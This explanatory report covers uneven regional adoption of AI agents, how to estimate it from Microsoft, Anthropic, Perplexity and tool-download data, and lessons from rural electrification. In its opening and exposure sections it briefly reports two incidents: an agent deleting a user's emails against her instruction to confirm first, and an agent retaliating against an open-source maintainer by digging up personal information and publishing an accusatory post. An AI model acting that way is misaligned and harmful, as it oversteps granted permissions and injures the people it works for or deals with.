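# Uneven adoption of AI agents across regions: forecasting it, and judging its effect on oversight and harm

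## What AI agents are and why it matters where they are used

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools to do things like browse the web, work with files or make payments. People use agents to clear inboxes, book flights, write software and chase debts, much more in some places than in others. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study of millions of users of an agent from the search company Perplexity, found that use per person rose steeply with national income.

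Uneven adoption matters for oversight, the ability of users, developers and public bodies to see and correct what agents do. Developers and regulators can correct only the failures they hear about. If most agents work for people in rich cities, most complaints and ratings probably come from those cities too, and people who adopt later may get systems and rules that fit other people's problems. The size of this effect depends on several quantities, which it helps to estimate separately.

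### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Yang and colleagues describe an agent's work as a three-phase cycle. The agent interprets the goal and drafts a plan, uses a tool to act on something outside itself, then observes the result and confirms or revises the plan.

One of their examples shows how an agent differs from a chatbot. A user wants to unsubscribe from every promotional email that arrives more than twice a month. A chatbot can explain where to find the unsubscribe link and how to set up a filter, but the user has to do the clicking. An agent with access to the mailbox can do the whole task from a one-sentence request, possibly without the user watching any of it. It plans a search for promotional mail and a count by sender, then runs the search and reads the results. If they include a bank that sends newsletters and fraud alerts from the same address, the agent has to change its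 plan before the next step. It opens the first unsubscribe page, is asked to log in, tries another route, and repeats the cycle until no frequent sender is left.

Unlike a chatbot's bad advice, an agent's mistake takes effect immediately, without anyone having to act on it. In February 2026, the agent OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting on her inbox, according to an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, treats this as a general problem with agents, because they act autonomously and so give people less chance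 to step in before a failure does harm.

The line between chatbots and agents is less clear than the inbox example suggests. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates an agent's autonomy (how much it does without further instructions) from its action space (what its tools allow it to do), and a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared ChatGPT with Codex, an agent from the same developer, OpenAI. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one outside tool, but so did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. Yang and colleagues require an agent to change something in the outside world, so for them sending an email counts and searching the web does not. The term "agentic AI" is also used inconsistently. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally reserves it for several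 coordinated agents working together, while many other writers apply it to a single agent. Comparing two figures for agent use therefore requires checking how each source defines it, because a loose definition includes a good deal of ordinary chatbot use.

### Adoption, intensity of use and delegation

Adoption is the share of a stated population that uses a technology at least once in a stated period. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but they counted only people already active on ChatGPT or Codex. The share among all people, including those who use neither, must be smaller.

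Intensity of use is how much each adopter uses the technology, for example in tasks per week. It can diverge wildly from adoption. That sliver of individual Codex users accounted for 16.5% of all the text that the two products generated for individual users. (Agents produce a lot of text per task, so their share of tasks was probably lower.)

Published figures often combine adoption with intensity of use. In the Perplexity data, people who got access to the agent first made nine times as many agent requests per user as people who got it last. Part of that gap comes from adoption, since the first group was about 2.2 times as likely to use the agent at all. Among people who did use it, the first group made roughly four times as many requests each. But the first group had up to 15 weeks to make requests and the last group had just under three, so the early adopters may not have used the agent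 more per week than the later ones.

Delegation means handing a task to an agent to carry out, rather than asking for help while doing it oneself. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out that the user hands over decisions as well as labour. An instruction such as "fix this code" leaves the agent to decide how to fix it, what else to change and how to report back. People can delegate more work without delegating more tasks if each task is larger. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one job that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6% between December 2025 and May 2026.

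Delegation also differs from delegability, the share of work that current agents could technically take over. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, distinguish four nested layers: what AI can do, what existing tools make usable, what workers actually use, and what workers delegate to AI. To observe the innermost layer, they collected about 888,000 public files of standing instructions for agents and matched them against nearly 18,000 descriptions of job tasks from a US occupational database. Delegation fell among the best-paid and most educated occupations, and technical feasibility could not explain the drop. A forecast that treated delegability as a measure of use would therefore overestimate use in those jobs. The files come mostly from technically sophisticated early adopters, and the researchers kept only those in English, so although the study is good evidence that delegation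 and delegability differ, it is a poor guide to the size of the gap in any particular region.

### From use to failures, and from failures to fixes

Three multiplications connect the use of agents to the failures that anyone hears about:

exposure = population × adoption × intensity of use

harmful failures = exposure × harm rate

recorded failures = harmful failures × reporting probability

Exposure is the number of occasions on which an agent could cause harm, such as tasks carried out or people affected. The harm rate is the number of harmful failures per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that a harmful failure is recorded where developers, researchers or regulators can see it.

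In the last link, which has no formula, recorded failures and feedback data influence fixes and rules. Feedback data are the ratings, corrections, usage logs and test tasks that developers use to train or adjust a model. Fixes then change the harm rate, making the chain a loop.

Delegation enters these formulas only through the choice of unit. An agent has many more chances to go wrong in an eight-hour job than in filling out a single web form. If people in one region delegate long jobs and people in another delegate short ones, "one task" means different things in the two regions, and that difference will look like a difference in harm rates.

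Keeping the factors apart matters because a bare count of incidents combines them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the point that a rising count may mean more harm per use, more use, or more reporting, each of which calls for a different response. Likewise, a region with no recorded failures might have safe agents, hardly any agents, or nobody recording failures.

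For self-driving cars, the data exist to make this separation. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared 75 incidents from a database of news reports with the miles autonomous cars had driven in California, which the state records, to get a rate per mile. There is no comparable public measure of how much agents are used. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most kinds of AI harm, figures on deployment and use either do not exist or are private. A forecaster therefore usually has to estimate exposure from adoption and intensity.

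*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that severe outcomes are so rare that proving one driving system safer than another takes hundreds of millions of miles. By the same logic, regions where people use agents least will wait longest before they can measure their own rates of rare, serious harm. Until then, analysts may use the rate from a region with heavier use, but this is safe only if the two regions' tasks, languages and users are similar enough. There is some reason to doubt that they are, because the *International AI Safety Report* notes that current systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

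A precise question guards against much of this. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For the inbox case, one might ask how many tasks per year end in deletions the user had forbidden, among tasks in which an agent has permission to delete the user's email. Adding "in Region B" to that question shows which number is missing.

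### Two invented regions

Region A and Region B are invented, and so are their numbers. All the later arithmetic uses these regions because their round figures make it easy to see which assumption most affects a result.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people | 100 million | 300 million |
| Adoption | 5% | 1% |
| Users | 5 million | 3 million |
| Tasks per user per week | 20 | 10 |
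| Exposure, in tasks per week | 100 million | 30 million |

How far B is behind A depends on the measure. The adoption rate is five times higher in A, but B has three times as many people, so A has only two-thirds more users. Total exposure is a little over three times higher in A. The gap is widest per working-age person, at one task a week in A and one every ten weeks in B. Total exposure is the figure to use for judging where most failures will happen, while exposure per person is closer to what a resident of either region would notice.

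B's total use can also overtake A's while B's adoption rate is still lower. If B's users stay at 10 tasks a week, B matches A's 100 million tasks once its adoption reaches 3.3%, well short of A's 5%. A forecast that tracks only adoption would miss the point at which agents begin doing more work in B, the larger and poorer-served population, than in A.

### Regions within countries, and people who use no agent

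"Region" here means a country, a rural or urban area within one, or a group of people who share a language. National averages can hide large differences within a country. Suppose a quarter of Region B's working-age people live in cities, where 4% of them use agents, and nobody in the countryside does. Region B would still have 3 million users and a national rate of 1%, but that rate would not match the rate in either the cities or the countryside. Language groups span borders, and they may be the better unit for judging how well an agent works.

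It is harder to say where an agent is used when the people it affects are not the people using it. Nutun, a South African company, runs a debt-collecting agent called Zoey, which made more than 1.8 million calls in a single month (Cline, 2026, *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*). The people it called did not have to adopt anything, so a survey of agent users would miss them all, and a survey of firms would find one adopter. At that pace, about 400,000 calls a week, this one company would add more than 1% to Region B's exposure. This kind of exposure also does not arrive last in places with fewer users. Nutun developed Zoey in its South African operations, which served as an "innovation sandbox", before preparing it for global deployment in November 2026 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector*).

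People harmed by an agent may be unable to find out who deployed it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain widely used open-source plotting software, turned down a code change from an agent. The agent then searched for personal information about him and published a post accusing him of prejudice. His account, in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), asks whoever deployed the agent to get in touch, because he had no way of finding out who it was. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found more widely that the party who gives an agent permission is often not the party who needs a remedy. Those who need a remedy rarely get notice or a way to challenge what happened. For harms like these, it makes sense to measure exposure by counting the people affected in the region where they live, even if the agent's owner is elsewhere.

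## Measuring where agents are used today

The best country-by-country figures cover all generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or code on request. Most users of generative AI use chatbots. Figures on agents come from individual companies or software downloads, and they give much weaker evidence of where users live. A forecaster needs the general figures to see how many people use any AI, and the agent figures to judge how much agent use differs from general use.

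### Microsoft's share of working-age people

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each of 147 economies who used a generative AI product in a given period. It also publishes averages for the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and the poorer economies. The estimated averages were 24.7% and 14.1% for the second half of 2025 (Microsoft, 2026), and 27.5% and 15.4% for the first quarter of 2026 (Microsoft, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026). The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported that the second-quarter figures, released in September 2026, were 28.8% and 16.2% (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

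| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. The same four rows of data support both the claim that the South is falling further behind and the claim that it is growing about as fast as the North, so anyone quoting the series should say which measure they are using.

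About two-thirds of the world's generative AI users live in the South, despite its much lower rate of use. This estimate follows from the world rate of 18.8% in the second quarter, which, combined with the rates for the North and South, implies that about a fifth of working-age people live in the North.

News reports of the series need checking against Microsoft's own reports. IT之家's headline gives quarterly growth of 1%, but a rise from 17.8% to 18.8% is one percentage point, or nearly 6% more users. The same article puts the United Arab Emirates at 70.1%, while a Thai news agency, อินโฟเควสท์ (2026), reports 73.3%. The Chinese article probably reused the 70.1% from Microsoft's first-quarter report.

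### How Microsoft gets from Windows computers to whole populations

Microsoft cannot see most of the people it is counting. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how it fills the gap, by multiplying three numbers:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

The first number comes from diagnostic records that Windows computers send to Microsoft, which include visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, since including them would lower the AI share. Many users, particularly in parts of Europe, refuse to send records at all. Where a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, the researchers blend its AI share with the world's. If 40% of a country's recorded users use AI, the world average is 20%, and the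 country's opt-in rate is half the world average, the method gives the country 30%. This makes estimates from small samples less erratic, but it may also make countries with many refusals look closer to the world average than they are.

The second number is a rescaled score, though it looks like a percentage of people. Misra and colleagues estimate computers and tablets per working-age person, then rescale the results so that the lowest country gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. If the lowest country had two devices for every hundred people, the formula would treat it as having ten. The researchers added this floor to avoid unrealistically low estimates in places with few computers. Figures for the poorest countries therefore depend heavily on this choice, and they may well be too high.

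The adjustment for phones assumes that people split their AI use between phone and computer in the same proportion as the rest of their web use. It also assumes that using AI on one device makes a person neither more nor less likely to use it on the other. If 10% of a country's people use AI on a computer and the web-traffic ratio implies that 15% use it on a phone, the method adds the two and subtracts an overlap of 1.5%, giving 23.5%. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the true figure would be 15%. Misra and colleagues accept that the real overlap is probably larger and expect a slight overestimate. The possible error is largest where people divide their time evenly between phones and computers and smallest where nearly everyone relies on a phone, so it could exaggerate the lead of countries where computers are common.

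Coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Countries with little traffic or fewer than two million people have no figure of their own, and the researchers pool some of them into regions. For example, Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda and five of their neighbours share a single East African estimate.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) republishes Microsoft's numbers with the same warning about coverage. A forecaster who finds a figure on that site, in a news story and in Microsoft's report has only one independent estimate.

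### Website traffic and the choice of denominator

The World Bank has estimated use across country income groups from ChatGPT traffic data from Semrush, a web analytics company. It expresses adoption as a share of internet users. Misra and colleagues object that this leaves out the roughly one-third of the world's people who lack reliable internet access.

The choice of base population considerably changes the measured gap between North and South. In Microsoft's first-quarter report, 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South had internet access. Dividing the shares of people using AI by those figures gives usage rates of about 31% among connected people in the North and 23% in the South, which reduces the North's lead from 1.8 times to 1.3 times. The whole working-age population is the right base for estimating exposure, because people without internet access account for almost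 no use. The connected population is more useful for asking what might happen once access improves.

Traffic data also count visits rather than people, so someone who uses both a phone and a laptop may be counted twice. A virtual private network can make a visitor in one country appear to be in another. A study of ChatGPT alone will also undercount use in places where people mostly use other products.

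### Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes an index of where people use its chatbot, Claude.ai. Anthropic calculates it as

usage index = country's share of all Claude.ai use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age population

A value of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its population. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, Indonesia at 0.36, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. Countries with 1% higher GDP per head tended to have an index 0.7% higher. At that rate, a country with ten times the GDP per head of another would have an index about five times as high (10 to the power of 0.7). This figure compares countries at one time, so it doesn't show that a country whose income grows by 1% will use Claude 0.7% more.

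Anthropic's index reflects both how many people use its products and how much they use them, and it tends to give more extreme results than Microsoft's count of users. Microsoft's figure for Canada in late 2025 was 35.0%, or 2.1 times its world average, while Canada scored 2.9 on Anthropic's index. The difference could come from heavier use per person or from a customer base that leans towards people in technical jobs. In either case, the index doesn't measure a whole country's AI use, because a country where most people prefer a rival product will score low however much AI it uses.

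The index is based on shares, so it also cannot show growth. If use doubled everywhere, every country would keep its score. A country with a low score can still have high total use. Anthropic (2026) ranked India second to the United States in total Claude.ai use, a few months after giving it an index of 0.27. The same release reported that income still accounted for much of the difference in use between countries, while use was becoming more even across US states.

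Anthropic updated its public data in June 2026, but the index covers only chatbot use. Companies that build agents on Claude mostly reach the model through a separate programming interface, and Anthropic's November 2025 figures for that interface had no regional breakdown, according to the comparison of usage studies in *How are AI agents used?*

### An agent in a browser

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on agent use by country. They studied people who used Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, on a computer between 9 July and 22 October 2025. They excluded only business and government accounts, logged-out users and people who had opted out of having their data kept for training. In the 100 countries with the most agent users, the number of users per million people had a correlation of 0.85 with GDP per head and 0.75 with average years of schooling, with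 users and GDP on logarithmic scales (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight line). Agent requests per million people gave almost the same results.

These are strong correlations, but Perplexity's staged release of Comet probably strengthened them. Comet went first to subscribers paying $200 a month and to selected people from a waiting list. Subscribers paying $20 a month got it from mid-August, starting in the United States, and university students got it in early September. It became available to everyone worldwide on 2 October. So for 12 of the study's 15 weeks, most people had to pay, be a student or come off a waiting list. A $20 subscription takes a much larger share of monthly income in Nigeria than in Norway.

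The earliest users were only 4.3% of Comet users but made 18.9% of all agent requests. Their ninefold lead in requests per person partly reflects their longer access. Having many early subscribers would be enough to make a country look like a heavy user. Repeating the country comparison using only people who joined after 2 October would show how much of the income effect remains when access is free.

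Choosing the 100 countries with the most agent users also leaves out those with the fewest, where forecasters most need help. The results predate an updated agent that Perplexity released to all users in November 2025. Perplexity researchers published another study in 2026, but Johnston and colleagues describe it as a comparison of two of the company's products on matched tasks, which is a different question from who uses agents where.

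### Downloads of agent tools

*How are AI agents used?* covers 177,436 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. This means it does not depend on one developer's customers. Developers publish the tools in bundles called servers, and public software registries record how often each server is downloaded.

By this measure, agent use is very concentrated. The United States accounted for about 50% of downloads, Western Europe for about 20% and China for about 5%. The paper is inconsistent about the US and Chinese shares. The US share is 57% in its conclusion, and China's is 11% in a table covering all tools, including those that only read or analyse data. A forecaster should use the range for each country rather than a single figure.

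The map is based on a small share of the bundles in the study. Only one of the two registries records the country of a download, and only for some bundles. Of the 11,174 bundles containing tools that can act on the outside world, 528 had a breakdown of downloads by country for the year to October 2025.

A download records an installation, which may lead to thousands of tool calls or none. The study's example of a typical download is someone adding tools to a coding agent on a new virtual machine, a rented share of a computer in a data centre, so the recorded address is the data centre's. Singapore, with around six million people, had about 5% of downloads, the same share as China. Singaporeans are heavy AI users by every measure, but Singapore also hosts data centres that serve much of Asia, and an unknown part of that 5% surely belongs to people in Indonesia, India or elsewhere. Counting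 downloads by data centre location would also inflate the figure for the United States.

Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay for access to many companies' models, suggest that the concentration is partly real. Customers with billing addresses in the United States accounted for 47.2% of the text processed through OpenRouter between May and November 2025, and this share doesn't depend on where data centres are located. But both the OpenRouter and download data mostly cover software developers, and software and IT tools made up 90% of the downloads. Neither source is therefore much of a guide to where people use agents for tasks such as booking travel or chasing invoices.

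The study is more useful for tracking change over time. Tools that take actions, such as sending an email or editing a file, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Total downloads also grew, from 0.08 million in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Public tools can also be an early sign of new uses. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A forecaster could watch for tools made for a particular country's banks, tax forms or messaging apps, which would suggest that developers there had begun to build agents for local use.

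### Codex, and the difference between people and organisations

Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of people on business plans had used Codex in the 28 days before mid-June 2026, compared with fewer than 1% of individual users. Codex produced 63.3% of the text that organisational users got from ChatGPT and Codex combined. For OpenAI's own staff, the share was 99.8%.

These figures are global, but they matter for regional estimates because the mix of accounts differs between places. Suppose 30% of OpenAI's users in one country are on business plans and 5% in another. If the global rates of 1% for individuals and 17.3% for organisations held in both countries, 5.9% of users in the first would use Codex, compared with 1.8% in the second. The mix of accounts alone would make the first country's rate more than three times as high.

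They also show that chatbot use can be a very poor proxy for agent use. Counting all of OpenAI's individual customers as agent users in June 2026 would have overstated Codex use among them at least a hundredfold. Agent use may also be distributed differently across countries. The United States had 26% of Claude.ai use in November 2025 but about half of agent-tool downloads, even though Claude.ai is not available in China, which should if anything raise the American share of its use. Data centres and the large number of developers in the download figures explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it, given the OpenRouter billing data. Agent use is probably more concentrated in rich countries than chatbot use is.

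These figures go out of date quickly. Weekly use of Codex grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, while the country figures for Comet and for agent tools stop in October 2025. Microsoft's reports include a more recent measure of agents' work, the number of proposed code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share software. That number rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. It counts tasks, so it is closer to measuring exposure than a count of users is, but it covers only programming on one site, and Microsoft reported it only as a worldwide total.

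### Chinese platforms

China has about a fifth of the world's workers, and all of these measures cover it poorly. ChatGPT and Claude.ai are not available there, Microsoft's records are partial, and the registry with country data serves mainly Western developers. The measures miss anyone in China who downloads agent tools from a local copy of the registry or uses an agent inside a Chinese app. *How are AI agents used?* notes that research on usage has focused on US-based platforms, with little evidence on Chinese ones.

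The gap also affects the world average and other countries' shares. If Microsoft's estimate for China were wrong by five percentage points, the world average would be wrong by about one point, which is as much as it rose in the second quarter of 2026. If Chinese developers installed ten times as many agent tools as the registry shows, China's 5 downloads in every 100 would become 50, the total would become 145, and the American share would fall from 50% to 34%. The factor of ten is hypothetical, but the download data don't rule it out.

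Forecasters could look for a better figure in Chinese developers' usage reports and China's official internet surveys. Until they have one, it is safer to report results for the world outside China and give a separate estimate for China, with a wide range.

### Combining the measures into a range

These measures count different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. A better method is to start with a region where agent use is fairly well known and estimate, for each measure, how far below it we would expect another region to be. The invented Regions A and B illustrate this method.

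The first step is to fix the question, which here is what share of working-age people in Region B had an agent carry out at least one task for them in the past 28 days. The next step is to estimate the same share for Region A. A survey is the natural source, but *How are AI agents used?* warns that surveys often fail to separate agents from chatbots, so the survey question has to describe what an agent does rather than only ask about "AI". We will assume such a survey gives 5%.

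The general AI figures give an upper limit for agent use in B. If 30% of people in A and 12% in B use generative AI, B's rate is two-fifths of A's. Applying that ratio to A's rate of agent use gives 2% for B. This is probably too high, since agent use seems to be more concentrated in rich places than chatbot use.

Income gives a rough check. If A is ten times as rich per head as B, Anthropic's relationship between income and AI use implies that people in B use about a fifth as much AI each. B's users carry out half as many tasks a week as A's, so B's adoption rate would be about two-fifths of A's, or 2% again. This agreement adds only limited support, because both figures mostly describe chatbots and closely follow national income.

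Agent-tool downloads give a lower limit for B's adoption rate. If A has 20% of the downloads and B has 3%, and B has three times as many people, then B's downloads per head are one-twentieth of A's. After adjusting again for B's lighter use per person, its adoption rate would be one-tenth of A's, or 0.5%. This is probably too low, because some of B's users run their agents in A's data centres and others never use a public registry.

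| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in Region B | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Users | 1.5 million | 3 million | 6 million |
| Tasks per week, at 10 per user | 15 million | 30 million | 60 million |

The middle column is the square root of the product of the two limits. This suits a number that might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, whereas the ordinary average, 1.25%, would be too close to the upper limit. Region A has 100 million tasks a week, which is more than B has anywhere in its range. This assumes that B's users each do only 10 tasks a week. If they did 20, as A's users do, B's high case would be 120 million, more than A's total. It is therefore worth measuring how many tasks B's users do before refining the adoption rate.

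Two checks can widen the range. If the inputs do not come from about the same date, the limits should move apart to allow for growth in between. If the companies behind the measures do not operate in Region B, the download figure is no longer a useful lower limit, because low downloads could mean that people use local products.

A survey in Region B would narrow the range more than any further work on the indirect measures. If the true rate were 1%, a random sample of 2,000 people would contain about 20 users and give a 95% range of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. But with so few users, even a few misunderstandings can distort the result. If one in a hundred non-users took "agent" to mean a chatbot and answered yes, the measured rate would be about 2%, and nobody would be able to tell it was wrong. Asking people to describe the last task an agent completed for them would catch most of these mistakes.

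## What rural electrification and broadband teach about late adopters

Knowing where people use AI agents today isn't enough to predict when people elsewhere will start. Forecasters often draw analogies with older technologies that reached cities first, commonly electricity and broadband. In both cases, late adopters were waiting for more than a wired connection. The two histories also differ in some ways, so a forecaster has to decide which parts apply to agents.

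### Why most American farms had no electricity

*Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) reports that the share of American non-farm households with electricity rose from 5% in 1900 to 85% in 1930. By then, fewer than 10% of farms had it.

Private power companies were slow to build rural lines mainly because of the cost per customer. A trade magazine estimated in 1925 that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in rural areas. Rural lines cost around $2,000 a mile until the mid-1930s, according to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013). At that price, a line cost about $667 per rural customer, compared with $10 to $40 per city customer if city lines cost the same per mile.

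The companies also doubted that farmers would use much electricity. In the 1920s a trade association supervised the building of lines to 359 rural families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000. The eight farms in a trial at Red Wing, Minnesota, used 50% more electricity than predicted, but the farmers had free use of appliances. The trial therefore showed what a fully equipped farm would consume rather than what farmers would buy.

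In *Powering American Farms* (2023), the historian Richard Hirsh disputes the familiar story that companies ignored farms until the government stepped in. He found that private firms quadrupled the number of farms with electricity between 1923 and 1933. A review in the Indiana Magazine of History accepts that companies did not wholly neglect farmers, but objects that Hirsh often takes the companies' promoters at their word. So few farms had electricity to begin with that, even after the fourfold increase, nearly nine in ten still had no power in 1935.

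### How the loans and cooperatives worked

President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 to lend money for rural power lines. According to *Bias Against Rural America Hampered Electrification*, its first head, Morris Cooke, expected private companies to do 90% of the work because he thought running a utility was too complicated for rural people. But many companies never applied because they believed the low rates the agency required would make the lines unprofitable. Instead, 90% of the money went to cooperatives, which are non-profit utilities owned by their customers.

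Farmers who wanted power first marked their farms on a county map and asked a supplier for a wholesale price. If the agency judged that the project could repay a loan, the group formed a cooperative, got permission to cross people's land, and borrowed for 25 years at about 3%. Each member risked only a $5 fee. The agency also offered five-year loans for wiring houses, drafted a model law for states to adopt, and trained managers and bookkeepers. Its engineers doubled the distance between poles and cut the cost of a line to $850 a mile.

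The cooperatives had less independence than their legal form suggests. Kline (2002), in *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity*, used the agency's archives to show that officials in Washington tried to manage every detail, down to approving typewriter purchases.

Kitchens and Fishback's figures for a typical project show that cheaper credit lowered customers' repayments and cheaper lines lowered them more. A $230,000 loan paid for 250 miles of line to about 800 customers, or 3.2 customers a mile, almost the same density that had put private companies off. Repayments came to $1.36 a month per customer. They would have been $1.68 at the 5% interest typical of farm mortgages. At the old price of $2,000 a mile, the network would have cost $500,000 and the monthly repayment would have been nearly $3.

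Even within a programme for remote farms, the agency favoured places closer to the existing grid, where power was cheaper to deliver. But Kitchens and Fishback found that distance from power plants and transmission lines explained only about 3% of the variation in lending per farm between counties. So even a real cause that officials openly act on may not help much in predicting which place will be next.

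### How fast farms caught up

Published figures for the share of farms with electricity differ a little, but all show a steep rise after 1935.

| Year | Farms with electricity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 3.2% | Kitchens and Fishback |
| 1930 | 10% or 13% | Kitchens and Fishback; Kline |
| 1935 | Under 12% | Hirsh |
| 1950 | Over 80% or over 90% | Hirsh; Kitchens and Fishback |
| 1954 | 93% | Kline |

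The adoption lag is the time between a leading group reaching a given level of use of a technology and a later group reaching the same level. Electricity reached 5% of non-farm households in 1900 and 5% of farms between 1925 and 1930, a lag of more than 25 years. It reached 85% of non-farm households in 1930 and 85% of farms around 1950, a lag of about 20 years. Because the lag depends on the level of use, a forecaster who quotes one for electricity should state the level.

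Extending the early trend would have given a very poor forecast. Farm electrification rose by about nine percentage points in the decade to 1935, and at that pace it would have reached only 25% by 1950. A growth curve might have done better, but no curve fitted in 1935 could have included the effects of a lending agency that had just opened.

It is less clear how much of the rise was due to the REA. Its loans paid for lines to more than 956,000 farms by 1940, more than doubling the number with electricity. Yet Woodslane's *Powering American Farms*, a bookseller's summary of Hirsh's book, says private firms connected more farms than the REA did until 1950. Both statements can be true if the second includes the roughly 750,000 farms that had power before the REA began lending. Attributing the whole rise after 1935 to the loans would exaggerate what a similar policy could do for the adoption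 of AI agents.

### How farm families used electricity

Many people can be reluctant to use a technology even where the connection rate is high. Kline distinguishes farmers who opposed the lines, those who declined to buy the equipment, and those who used it in ways its promoters had not intended.

Most open opposition was about land. In Wisconsin, a cooperative put up poles on a couple's farm without permission. The husband chopped them down and parked the family car on the fallen wires, and his wife sat in it with a shotgun while he finished the ploughing.

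Far more people simply didn't buy electricity. Cost was a major reason, but an REA employee reported that many farmers who could easily afford it did not think it worthwhile. Some wanted gravel roads first, while others distrusted a government agency or had lost money in earlier cooperatives.

Those who did connect bought appliances selectively. In a 1941 survey of REA customers, 90% had a radio and 85% an electric iron, but only 42% had a refrigerator, 18% a water pump and 3% a milking machine. These customers had been connected for 19 months on average, so the figures describe early use. Kline suspects that people with few appliances were less likely to reply, which would mean true ownership was lower.

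Many of these choices made sense on a farm. A wood stove cooked dinner, heated the kitchen and supplied hot water for washing, while an electric range only cooked. The range also used a lot of power and didn't work during the frequent outages. Manufacturers responded with a stove that burned wood or coal on one side and ran on electricity on the other. Some families switched their refrigerators off in winter, or went back to kerosene lamps once they had used the electricity covered by the minimum monthly bill.

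The equivalent mistake with agents would be to assume that people who use only one or two functions will go on to use them all. They may have found the part that suits them. The product may also change to fit late adopters, as happened with the combined stove, provided its makers notice what those adopters are doing.

### What electricity changed

Kitchens and Fishback compared changes in 1,377 mostly rural counties that received different amounts of REA lending. They estimate that the average loan, $77 per farm in 1967 dollars, made the value of a county's farm output about 3% higher than it would otherwise have been, though output still fell during the Depression. The loans also accounted for about 13% of the fall in infant deaths in the counties that received them. As a check, they looked for the same pattern in the 1920s, before the loans existed, and found none.

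Lewis and Severnini followed rural counties for much longer and used the opening of large power plants nearby to identify which ones got electricity early. In the short run, local incomes hardly changed, but farmland and houses became more valuable. They calculate from the rise in land values that the average farm household would have given up 24% of its annual income for electricity. About 60% of the benefit came from better living conditions at home rather than from farming.

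The differences then grew. By 2000, decades after every county had power, counties that got it early had 15% more people and 18% more jobs than similar counties that got it late. Early counties near cities seem to have attracted suburbs, which then attracted more people.

This last result may not hold for agents. Electricity gave one place an advantage over its neighbours, and the houses and businesses built there stayed. An agent can work for someone anywhere with a connection, so firms don't have to settle where adoption came first. Early use could still bring lasting advantages in skills or influence over the product, but the county data are not evidence for that.

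### Kenya, Rwanda and India

Recent evidence from poorer countries, some of it experimental, is much less encouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) studied 150 communities in western Kenya where about 95% of households had no grid connection, despite living within 600 metres of a transformer. They chose 2,289 of these unconnected households and randomly assigned each community a connection price. Households offered a discount had eight weeks to pay.

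| Price of a connection | Households at that price | Share that connected |
|---|---|---|
| $398 (the normal price) | 1,150 | 1.3% |
| $284 | 380 | 7.1% |
| $171 | 379 | 23.7% |
| Free | 380 | Nearly all |

Both the Kenyan government and the researchers had expected more people to accept at the intermediate prices. A survey that didn't mention a payment deadline would have misled them further. At $171, 57.6% of households said they would accept a connection, but only 27.2% said so if they had to pay within six weeks. The second figure was close to what people did, which suggests that many wanted electricity but could not raise the money in time. A survey about agents should therefore state the real price and when payment is due.

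Connected households used very little power, averaging about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with around 70 for neighbours who had connected before the experiment and 190 in Nairobi. When Lee and colleagues returned about 16 and 32 months after connection, they found no meaningful change in assets, spending, health or children's test scores.

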